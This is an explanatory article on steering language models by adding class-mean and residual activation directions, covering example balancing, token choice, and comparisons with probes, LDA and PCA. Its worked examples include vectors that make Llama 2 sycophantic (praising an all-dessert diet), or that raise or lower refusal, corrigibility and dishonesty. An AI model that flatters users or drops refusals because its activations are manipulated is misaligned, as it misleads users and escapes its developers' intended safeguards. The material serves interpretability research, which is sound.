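# Steering language models with class-mean and residual directions

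## What a steering vector is and what it changes

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken some property of its output. The property can be a topic, an emotional tone, the language of the reply, or a habit such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Steering does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so the model behaves as before once the researcher stops adding the vector.

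*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. A user writes that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion. Adding a sycophancy vector at one layer of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, produces a reply that this is a great idea. Subtracting the same vector produces a reply that doesn't recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

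Researchers compute most steering vectors by averaging a model's internal state over examples that have a property, then subtracting the average over examples that lack it. The result is a class-mean direction. Sometimes they remove an unwanted part of this direction, and what remains is a residual direction.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token 1777. A table learned in training then supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, each vector contains 1,600 numbers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart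 and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the first steering experiments, which were run on this model.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. The process then repeats with that token appended, so each choice depends on the ones before it.

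A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds it:

activation after layer 5 = activation after layer 4 + attention output of layer 5 + MLP output of layer 5

The same holds for layer 4, layer 3 and so on down. The activation at any layer therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the numbers along the way. The running total is called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. The name comes from an older term in network design, where a layer's "residual" is the correction that it adds to its input.

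### The operation h + αv

Steering is one more addition to the stream. Let h be the activation of a token at the chosen layer, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. The researcher replaces

h with h + αv

and lets the model carry on. With three numbers instead of 1,600, if h is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v is (1, 0, −0.5) and α is 2, the new activation is (2.2, −1.0, −0.5). A negative α pushes the opposite way. Only the product αv enters the sum, so a strength of 2 does exactly what a strength of 1 does with a vector twice as long. A published α therefore means little without the length of the vector and the usual size of the activations.

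Because the residual stream is a running total, the activation at every later layer contains the added αv. It also contains the changes αv causes in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Nobody can work out those changes by looking at v, so the vector's effect has to be measured.

The formula also doesn't specify which tokens the vector is added to. Turner and colleagues added their vectors near the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the user's message, so the steering continues through the whole reply.

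### Origins

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors recovers some relations between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that a single step from male to female works for many words. The method was less reliable than this famous example implies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Meanwhile, researchers working on image generation found directions that add a smile to a face. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues showed that steering vectors exist for language models, but they had to run a new numerical optimisation to find each one.

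Turner and colleagues computed the vector by subtraction instead of searching for it. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the second activation from the first. When they added this difference to the model's activations, it continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of an insult. However, the prompts in a single pair differ in many ways, and the vector includes all of those differences. Panickssery and colleagues, who note that the single-pair method does not work consistently across behaviours, averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question ending in different answer letters. Averaging tends to cancel accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but any difference that all the pairs share remains, including unwanted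 ones. They named the method contrastive activation addition, or CAA. The 2024 conference version of their paper gives the first author's surname as Rimsky, so later work often cites it as Rimsky and colleagues.

### Properties as directions: a hypothesis

An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in 1,600-dimensional space, and a steering vector is a direction in which to move that point. Adding the same vector to every activation makes sense if the property being steered corresponds to one direction throughout the space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' version, adding a multiple of the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly, and the projection of an activation onto the direction (how far the activation extends along it) should roughly measure how strongly the property is present.

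The strong version of the hypothesis, that every property has a direction, is almost certainly false. Several language models represent the days of the week in a circle. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can mean "one day later". The weak version is that some properties have a direction, and a good deal of evidence supports it for sentiment, grammatical gender, refusal and other properties. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

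Lee and colleagues also object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute. Whenever a property has no direction, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". They want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. One of their examples shows how much the definition of the property matters. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) distinguished white pieces from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, so only this second description matched a direction.

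A steering vector that works need not be the only representation of its property. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where one direction pushes models towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures elsewhere in the same model may also affect refusal.

### Two meanings of "residual"

The literature on steering uses the word "residual" for two unrelated things, sometimes on the same page.

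"Residual" sometimes refers to the residual stream. In papers, a "residual-stream direction" is usually a difference between activations from that stream, for instance the activation for a sycophantic answer minus the activation for a frank one. No component has been removed from this difference, so "activation difference" is the clearer name.

"Residual" can also mean a remainder, in the mathematical sense. Suppose v is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0). The component of v along the unwanted direction is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4), the residual direction. If the French examples used to make a vector for French were also more polite than the English ones, a researcher might subtract the vector's component along a politeness direction.

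*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses "residual" in both senses, since it computes a direction from residual-stream activations, splits it in two, and calls one of the parts the residual. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) adds a further use, for differences between two groups of activations that comparing their averages misses, such as a difference in spread. When a paper reports results for a "residual vector", it is worth checking which of these the term refers to.

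### Three levels of effect

"The vector works" can mean that the vector changed the internal reading of the property, the next-token probabilities, or the generated text.

The internal reading is a measurement of the activations, made with a projection or a probe. Part of the change in this reading is automatic. At the layer where the researcher adds αv, the dot product of the activation with v rises by α times the squared length of v, whatever the rest of the model does, so that rise isn't evidence of anything. A reading at a later layer is more informative.

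Multiple-choice questions make next-token probabilities easy to measure. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave to the answer matching a behaviour, averaged over 50 questions. For corrigibility, roughly a readiness to accept correction and changes, the average was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no vector and 0.83 with the vector added.

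Evaluating the text that users see requires human readers or a judge model, which is a language model that scores the replies. The text sometimes changes along with the token probabilities. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, the tokens that gained the most probability were mainly related to weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

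The two measures can also give different results. Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors for three behaviours to two Llama 2 models and compared multiple-choice scores with free replies, which three judge models rated. Hallucination rose on both measures. The refusal vector strongly raised the probability of the refusing answer, but refusal in the free replies did not increase (a change of −0.13 points, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). With the sycophancy vector, the multiple-choice score fell slightly while the free replies became more sycophantic, by 1.11 points. Poor judging is an unlikely explanation, since human scorers agreed closely with the judge models on a sample of 180 replies. The original CAA paper already contained a hint of this mismatch. In its 13-billion-weight model, adding the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60,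 although the judge model found more sycophancy in the written replies.

A shift in probability may not change the text. If a token's probability triples from 0.1 to 0.3 while another token's is 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token will still pick the other one. A multiple-choice score also depends on a single token, often a letter, whereas a reply depends on hundreds. Even a direction that clearly separates prompts inside the model can fail to change what it writes. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction that separated two kinds of gambling and investment prompts, but adding it left the median wager unchanged.

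It is also unsafe to infer a model's internal state from a changed answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether effective vectors recreate the activation that a model has when it performs the task unaided. They tested a Qwen model on putting words into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activation, and they had very little effect when the researchers shrank them to natural size. These results show that a vector can produce the right answer without putting the model into the state that normally leads to it. They don't show how common this is, because there were only two cases and the researchers picked them because steering worked well in them.

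### The choices involved

Anyone building a steering vector has to choose the examples, how to compute the direction and whether to clean it, the layer, the strength, and how to test whether the vector works. Researchers have to set the test data aside before making the other choices, because any setting they pick by looking at results is fitted to the examples that produced those results. Panickssery and colleagues kept 50 questions per behaviour out of the computation of their vectors, but they also compared layers on those questions, so the figures for the best layer probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Gao and colleagues fixed the direction, layer, token position and strength for their main experiment before running any of its tests.

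## Choosing the examples and the activations to average

Averaging cancels only accidental differences between examples. If the sycophantic examples are longer than the others, or more often about politics, the sycophancy vector also represents length or politics. The vector also depends on which tokens the researcher uses. A text of 50 tokens has 50 activations at each layer, and the researcher has to pick one or average several.

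### Pairs, sets and generic text

The cleanest contrast is a matched pair, two texts that differ only in the property. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects per concept, generated by a Google model, and places each in a pair of short sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Because both sentences mention the chef, subtracting their activations largely removes the chef's contribution. The multiple-choice questions of Panickssery and colleagues work the same way, and so do translations. For example, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Kirtane and Huang, 2026) computes a vector for Swahili from the same questions in English and Swahili.

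Many properties don't allow this. A funny reply differs from a dull one in most of its words, so the researcher collects a set of each and relies on the two sets being alike, on average, in everything else. That is hard to guarantee, particularly when the researcher sorts the examples by whether the model got them right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the vector is the average activation for its successes minus the average for its failures. If the failures fall mostly in one class, the vector is close to the difference between the averages for "follows" and "contradicts", and may simply push the model towards a label. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, gave a vector with the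 same fault. One remedy the paper lists is to balance the successes and failures by class before subtracting.

Generic text can also serve as the negative class, which is convenient for a topic such as coffee that has no opposite. The steering benchmark AxBench uses one concept-free set for all its concepts. But the vector then includes whatever else distinguishes the positive examples from ordinary text, such as their format. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the mean of all the class averages. For an anger vector, that is the average across every emotion in the dataset, so whatever the emotional texts have in common cancels out. In the paper's tests, this change alone improved on the usual subtraction.

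### How an answer letter, a topic or text length gets in

Suppose a user writes that she has always voted for tax cuts and asks whether lower taxes help the economy. The options are (A) yes and (B) no. One prompt ends in A, the sycophantic answer, and the other ends in B. The researcher reads the activation at the letter and subtracts. As a simple model, the difference is

s + l

where s is the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and l is the difference between the letters A and B. If agreement is always option A, a thousand such pairs still average to s + l. If the researcher swaps the options in half of the pairs, those pairs give s − l and the overall average is s. This is counterbalancing. It has to be close to even, since a 70/30 split leaves s + 0.4l.

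The words "yes" and "no" should also be balanced, so the set should include questions on which agreeing with the user means answering no. When both prompts in a pair are about taxes, the topic cancels. But if every user in the set favours tax cuts, the sycophantic answer always favours them too, and the vector also contains support for tax cuts. Adding an equal number of users who oppose tax cuts removes it.

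Written replies, unlike single letters, can differ in length, for example if agreement takes one sentence and disagreement comes with an explanation. The researcher can match the lengths or discard the pairs that differ most. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds vectors from lists of clue words, drops any pair of lists that differ in length by more than two tokens. That filter and three others reduce 500 candidate pairs to about 130.

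Xenos and colleagues measured how much a skewed mix of topics in the training examples weakens steering. For ten AxBench concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of five topic groups and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. The skewed set lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept, fluency and instruction-following. Its vector pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss.

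Another way to deal with answer letters is to keep them constant. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ends both prompts of a pair with "Answer: (A)" and rearranges the options. Option A contains the user's preferred answer in the sycophantic prompt, and the answer the model gives when the user states no opinion in the other. The letter cancels within every pair, though the order of the options differs.

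Counterbalancing also has limits. The sum s + l is accurate only if the letter adds the same amount to every pair, which is only roughly true. A balanced vector can also still work better for one letter than for the other. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters, and "yes" and "no" where these were the answers, across 40 datasets. Steering still worked better for B answers in a corrigibility dataset and for A answers in a self-awareness dataset. Because the data were already balanced, more balancing can't fix this, so test results are worth reporting separately for each letter.

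Panickssery and colleagues suggest checking the dataset before steering by plotting the activations in two dimensions with PCA. In their format, the points always separate by answer letter. If the dataset captures the behaviour, they should also separate by behaviour. For refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model, this second separation appears suddenly at layer 10.

The source of the examples can matter even more than their balance. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built risk-taking vectors from nine kinds of contrast and tested them in four models on two gambling games and two questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of personalities, such as thrill-seekers, often changed the questionnaire answers, but they didn't change play clearly more than random vectors did in any of 40 combinations of method,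 model and game. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations but had little effect on the questionnaires, and only 7% of their effect carried over to the other game.

Vectors from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" often changed both, but that instruction also asks for a large number. After the researchers removed twelve directions for surface features, including quantity words, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on play, compared with 74% for vectors from the model's own choices. The 32% may be too low, since flipping many cards is part of taking a risk in this game.

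### The persona-vector pipeline

Writing contrasting prompts by hand is slow, so Runjin Chen and colleagues automated it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The researcher describes a trait, and a strong language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions the target model receives before the user's first message), forty questions and a scoring guide. Half the questions are for computing the vector and half for evaluating it.

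For example, the version in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses two opposing system prompts for empathy, one calling for "compassion and genuine care" and the other telling the model to focus on facts and dismiss the person's emotional state. A typical question is how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job.

The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt, ten times for each combination of question and prompt in the original pipeline. A judge model scores every response for the trait. Karny and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100 and keep a response only if it scores above 50 under the positive prompt or below 50 under the negative one. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, then computes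 the class-mean direction from these averages.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a version of this procedure to 240 traits, with 2,400 responses on each side of each trait. It discarded traits for which the opposed prompts didn't produce clearly different scores.

Kocielnik and colleagues' simplified version left out the filter and the tailored questions. Without the filter, responses in which a model declined the role, saying that as an AI it has no personal experiences, went into both averages. In place of tailored questions, it used twelve fixed ones written for the Big Five personality traits. Three of these asked about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks, so the risk-seeking answers also came out as disorganised. The vector raised the models' self-reported conscientiousness even though these answers suggested it would lower it, and it also raised every other trait on the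 questionnaire. Reading the examples can therefore reveal a confound, but it isn't a reliable way to predict the confound's effect.

A judge that scores only the trait and coherence can't remove a difference in length or style that all the good examples share, so the pipeline's output needs the same balance checks as a hand-written set.

### Which tokens to read

The methods described so far take activations from the answer letter, all the tokens of a response, or all the tokens of a prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) and four families of tasks. The tasks were to mention one of 11 everyday things such as coffee, to adopt one of seven styles or moods, to refuse every request, and to give nonsensical but readable answers.

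The researchers built each vector from 16 source prompts for its target behaviour. For an emoji-heavy style, a prompt-only source contains a question and the instruction to use many emojis, an answer-only source contains just a reply full of emojis, and a third kind contains the instruction, question and reply. The researchers took either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens, then steered the model on unrelated questions, such as what helps when feeling stuck. A reply counted as a success if a judge model rated it as readable and as showing the target behaviour.

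| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These success rates are averaged over the three models, the four task families and five ways of computing a vector (four for Qwen). Using activations from the last token of the prompt gave the highest success rate, although the behaviour has not yet appeared at that point. Averaging activations over answers that display the behaviour gave the lowest.

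Each score is inflated because the layer and strength were chosen to maximize it on the same questions. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison with five random splits of the questions, choosing the settings on one part and measuring success on the other. The last prompt token still beat the answer-only average, by 0.198 on Llama, 0.287 on Qwen and 0.281 on Gemma. The judge is a smaller concern because it agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 outputs, and a more lenient second judge also ranked the answer-only average last for every model.

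The lead over the average of prompt and answer is much less certain. That average scored slightly higher on Qwen (0.527 to 0.506) and for plain class-mean vectors on Gemma (0.786 to 0.767), where the answer-only average reached 0.324. Results for single tasks vary more. With class-mean vectors on Gemma and prompt-only sources, switching from the last token to the average reduced success at refusal from 0.537 to 0.050 but slightly improved it for the moods and styles. For someone building a class-mean vector, the safest conclusion is that the source text should include the instruction.

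### The state just before the behaviour

Ye and colleagues attribute the pattern to timing. At the end of the prompt, the model is preparing to produce the behaviour, and they argue that capturing this preparation is what makes a direction steer. Activations read after the behaviour has appeared mostly reflect what the model has already written. On this account, averaging over an answer can still work because a model halfway through a cheerful reply is also preparing to continue it.

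Ye and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. First, they wrote sources that stop just before the target word, such as "Mornings feel easier when I have my" for coffee. When an instruction and three worked examples preceded these sources, their last token gave the highest success on every model (0.389 on Llama, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.625 on Gemma). With the examples but no instruction, success fell to between 0.160 and 0.281, hardly better than the answer-only average. Both versions stop at the same point, so timing alone can't explain the results. They suggest that examples alone don't reliably prepare the model for the behaviour.

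The second test used 16 tasks with one short correct answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has no more of the answer to compute. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over texts that included the answer. However, the texts with the answer contained no instruction or worked examples, so the two conditions differed in more than when the activations were taken.

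For the third test, the researchers took the main direction from the activations just before the behaviour and removed it from the answer-based vectors. Success with the prompt-and-answer average fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama. So the two kinds of vector share a component that matters for steering. This doesn't show that the component represents preparation, because removing any direction that steers towards the target should weaken another vector for the same target.

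### Tail subtraction

Activations from just before the behaviour also contain much that is unrelated to it. The source for "dog" ends with a question about stress and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Part of the activation at "my" reflects the question, the chat format and the fact that a noun should follow. Ye and colleagues ran this ending, the tail, without the instruction and examples. The activations from the full text and from the tail alone had a cosine similarity of 0.77 on Gemma, 0.82 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama.

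Tail subtraction removes the shared part pair by pair:

activation difference = activation for the full text − activation for its tail alone

The researcher reads both activations at the last token and takes the difference between them, which Ye and colleagues call a residual. The researcher then averages the residuals over the source prompts.

| Model | Positive examples only | Minus a separate negative class | Minus the matching tail |
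|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The low scores in the first column show how much a negative class helps. Tail subtraction matches the two texts more closely, because both end in the same words. It also improved vectors computed with PCA, which scored 0.09 to 0.12 higher than with the separate negative class. But it has its own confound, because the full text is longer than the tail and contains an instruction and earlier turns of conversation that the tail lacks. Putting a neutral instruction and neutral examples before the tail would make the comparison stricter. The check with separate validation questions covered the prompt-only and worked-example sources but not tail subtraction, so the figures in the last column are probably somewhat too high.

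### When averaging works better

Two other groups prefer averages. Runjin Chen and colleagues compared response tokens with prompt tokens for their persona vectors and chose the average over the response. Ye and colleagues note the disagreement and add that the earlier comparison covered only a few traits. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the persona pipeline keeps the system prompt in the context while averaging over the response alone, a combination absent from the six sources in Ye and colleagues' table. Their class-mean vectors for moods and styles on Gemma also did about equally well with the last prompt token (0.934) and the average over prompt and answer (0.969).

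Kirtane and Huang found a larger gap between averaging over all tokens and using only the last one. They had Llama 3.1 solve maths problems in 12 languages after seeing worked examples in English. They computed the vector from texts that each contained six questions with answers, in English or in the other language. Without steering, the model solved 61.01% of the problems. A vector computed from activations averaged over all tokens raised this to 65.87%, while one computed from the last token lowered it to 59.92%. Averaging did better in 11 languages and equally well in Japanese, though they tested only one model on one dataset.

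Kirtane and Huang's explanation is that language is spread over the whole text, whereas the last token may be a punctuation mark that carries little information about the language. Their last token is also at a different point from the one Ye and colleagues favour. It follows a finished answer, usually a number, and the reasoning before that number is in English in both versions. The closest match in Ye and colleagues' table is the prompt with its answer, where the average also beat the last token, 0.426 to 0.248. Ye and colleagues also add their vectors while the model writes, to make a behaviour appear, whereas Kirtane and Huang add theirs to the prompt, most successfully to the English examples, and measure whether the model gets the sums right.

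For a property that runs through a whole text, such as its language, the natural first choice is to average activations across tokens. For something the model is about to do, such as refusing, the first choice is the activation at the last token of the prompt. Trying both takes little extra compute. *Persona Matters* computes the prompt average, the response average and the last-prompt-token activation from the same run of the model, and a researcher can compare such vectors on validation data.

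## Computing the class-mean direction

Once each example has its activation, computing the direction takes one line:

v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

The averaging works coordinate by coordinate, so v has as many numbers as each activation. When the examples are written responses, it is better to average over the tokens of each response first and then over the responses. Pooling all the tokens would give a 300-token response ten times the weight of a 30-token one.

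If every positive example p has a matching negative q, the researcher can also subtract within each pair and average the differences. With n pairs, the result is the same vector, because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ qᵢ

CAA averages the differences within pairs, while the persona pipeline subtracts one class's average from the other's. On the same paired data, they would give the same v, provided each example is in exactly one pair. The equality fails if a filter removes one member of a pair and leaves the other.

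### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the positives are (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the negatives are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 0), so their difference is v = (3, 2). Pairing the points in the order listed gives the differences (2, 0) and (4, 4), and swapping the partners gives (2, 2) and (4, 2). Both sets of differences average to (3, 2).

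Adding v once to the negatives moves them to (4, 3) and (4, 1), so their mean becomes (4, 2), the same as the positive mean. The negatives are still two units apart vertically, while the positives lie on a slant, because adding a fixed vector shifts every point equally and can't change how a class is spread out. Adding v to the positives as well moves them to (6, 3) and (8, 5), which is further out on average than any example in the data.

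The average also hides variation between pairs. Differences of (10, 1) and (−10, 1) average to (0, 1), which resembles neither of them. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a model that generates particle-physics data, notes that individual pairs can respond strongly and still cancel in the mean.

### More than two classes

With several classes, such as anger, joy, fear and sadness, each class gets its own vector:

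v for class k = mean(class k) − overall mean

The overall mean can be the average of all examples or the average of the class means. The two are equal when the classes are the same size. If 90% of the texts are joyful, the average of all examples lies close to the joy mean, and the joy vector shrinks to a tenth of the difference between the joy mean and the mean of the rest. Averaging the class means, as Xenos and colleagues do, avoids this. Even with two equal classes, the formula gives only half of the usual vector. In the example, the overall mean is (2.5, 1), so the vector for the positive class is (1.5, 1), and α has to double to produce the same effect.

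*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to prompts that vary in several ways at once. Each prompt describes an event between two months, such as January and March, and asks the model to complete a second interval of the same length that starts in a third month, such as May. The three months vary independently. The vector for "the first month is January" is the mean activation over all prompts with January in that place, minus the overall mean. Subtracting the overall mean and the three single-month vectors from an activation leaves a remainder that depends on combinations of months. These five parts add up exactly to the original activation.

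The correct answer depends on all three months together, so averaging over the other two months removes it from each single-month vector. To get a vector for the answer, a researcher has to group the prompts by answer.

### Classifiers and principal components

Instead of subtracting means, a researcher could train a probe to tell the classes apart and add its weights as the steering vector. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction along which the gap between the class means is largest relative to the spread within the classes. Its solution is

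w = Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies inside the classes and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the classes are widely spread.

In the example, the covariance matrices of the two classes sum to a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and w comes out as (4, −1). It separates the classes better than v does, with a squared gap between the projected means of 10 times the within-class variance, compared with 5.8 times for v. The second coordinate of w is negative, although the positives have the higher second coordinate on average. This is because the two coordinates rise and fall together among the positives, so subtracting a little of the second cancels some of the spread in the first. That helps when reading an activation, but adding (4, −1) to the negatives moves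 their second coordinate away from the positive mean.

Logistic regression, the usual method for training probes, learns a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts the class. When a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly and large weights aren't penalized, continued training turns the weight vector towards the direction perpendicular to the boundary with the widest margin. Here that boundary is vertical, so the direction is (1, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight.

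PCA run on the activations doesn't use the labels. Its result is close to v in this example only because the gap between the classes is the largest source of variation. If the texts varied more in length than in the property, PCA would return a direction close to the one for length. Researchers also run PCA on the pair differences. The usual centring step subtracts the average difference, which is v, so PCA finds only how the differences vary around v. The result then depends on which texts are paired.

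| Method | Direction in the example | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | (3, 2) | 1 |
| LDA | (4, −1) | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, fully trained | (1, 0) | 0.83 |
| PCA on the four activations | about (6, 5) | 0.99 |
| PCA on the pair differences | (1, 2), or (1, 0) with partners swapped | 0.87 or 0.83 |

The methods can agree much more closely on real activations. LDA gives exactly the class-mean direction when the classes are equally spread in every direction, and Pham and colleagues prove that the two stay strongly aligned when the spread is not too uneven. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on honest and dishonest responses, and on compassionate and dismissive ones. The resulting directions were close to the class-mean directions at every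 layer, though the classes formed well-separated clusters, which makes agreement easier.

The LDA direction is also hard to estimate from few examples. For activations of 1,600 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 1.28 million different entries, and a few hundred examples can't determine them. Some published methods use the LDA direction anyway, including the one in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which treats the within-class spread as noise to remove. Pham and colleagues compared the two directions on refusal in a Qwen and a Gemma model, with 128 prompts per class. The class-mean vectors had the stronger effect overall, and Pham and colleagues suspect that LDA had too few examples for its covariance estimate.

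### Reading a property and changing it

The direction that best separates the two classes can differ from the best vector to add, however much data is used. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains this with a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to the first.

Suppose truth is the direction (1, 0) and another feature, such as formality, is (1, 1). Formality varies a lot but is equally common in true and false statements, so it cancels in the difference between the class means, and the class-mean direction v points along (1, 0). A probe does better with (1, −1), because the dot product of (1, −1) with (1, 1) is zero, so formality doesn't affect the probe's output. But (1, −1) equals two units of truth minus one unit of formality, so adding it to the model's representation makes the representation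 both more true and less formal.

Marks and Tegmark therefore use v in their mass-mean probe as the direction to add, and Σ⁻¹v, the LDA direction, to classify new statements of the same kind as the training data. They also prove that, given unlimited data, logistic regression finds the direction of Σ⁻¹v if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

The researchers tested the vectors on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The prompt contained statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and the model had to label the last one true or false. They added each vector to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In each table cell, the first number is for turning false into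 true and the second is for the reverse.

| Training text | Logistic, 13B | Class mean, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Class mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| The same, plus negated statements | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Text with likely or unlikely endings | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

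With two further training sets included, the class-mean vector had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The difference was large in the smaller model and often slight in the larger one. Some of it may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that vector's own probe. Under this rule, a vector that points in a different direction from v is always shorter than v. In the two-dimensional example, the logistic direction would become (3, 0), with length 3 instead of 3.6.

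The training text for the last row of the table contained no factual claims, only passages that ended in a probable or an improbable token. Its probes classified truth poorly on several datasets, but the class-mean vector still had a large effect on the answers. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the vector could change the answers without representing truth.

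### Im and Li's theorem and experiments

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which single vector v brings each negative activation h₋ closest to its positive partner h₊. They measure closeness by the average squared distance

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The derivative with respect to v is 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], which is zero when v is the mean difference. The objective is convex, so this is the minimum. In each coordinate, this is the familiar fact that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. The theorem holds under almost no assumptions about the data, but it is only about distances between activations. We can't use it to draw conclusions about the text, because a small remaining distance in one direction may affect the output more than a large one in another.

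Im and Li also show that if logistic regression starts from weights of zero, with equally many examples in each class, the first training step goes exactly along v. Later steps turn away from v. In the example above, training starts along (3, 2) and ends near (1, 0). Stopping early or penalising large weights therefore gives a probe closer to the class-mean direction.

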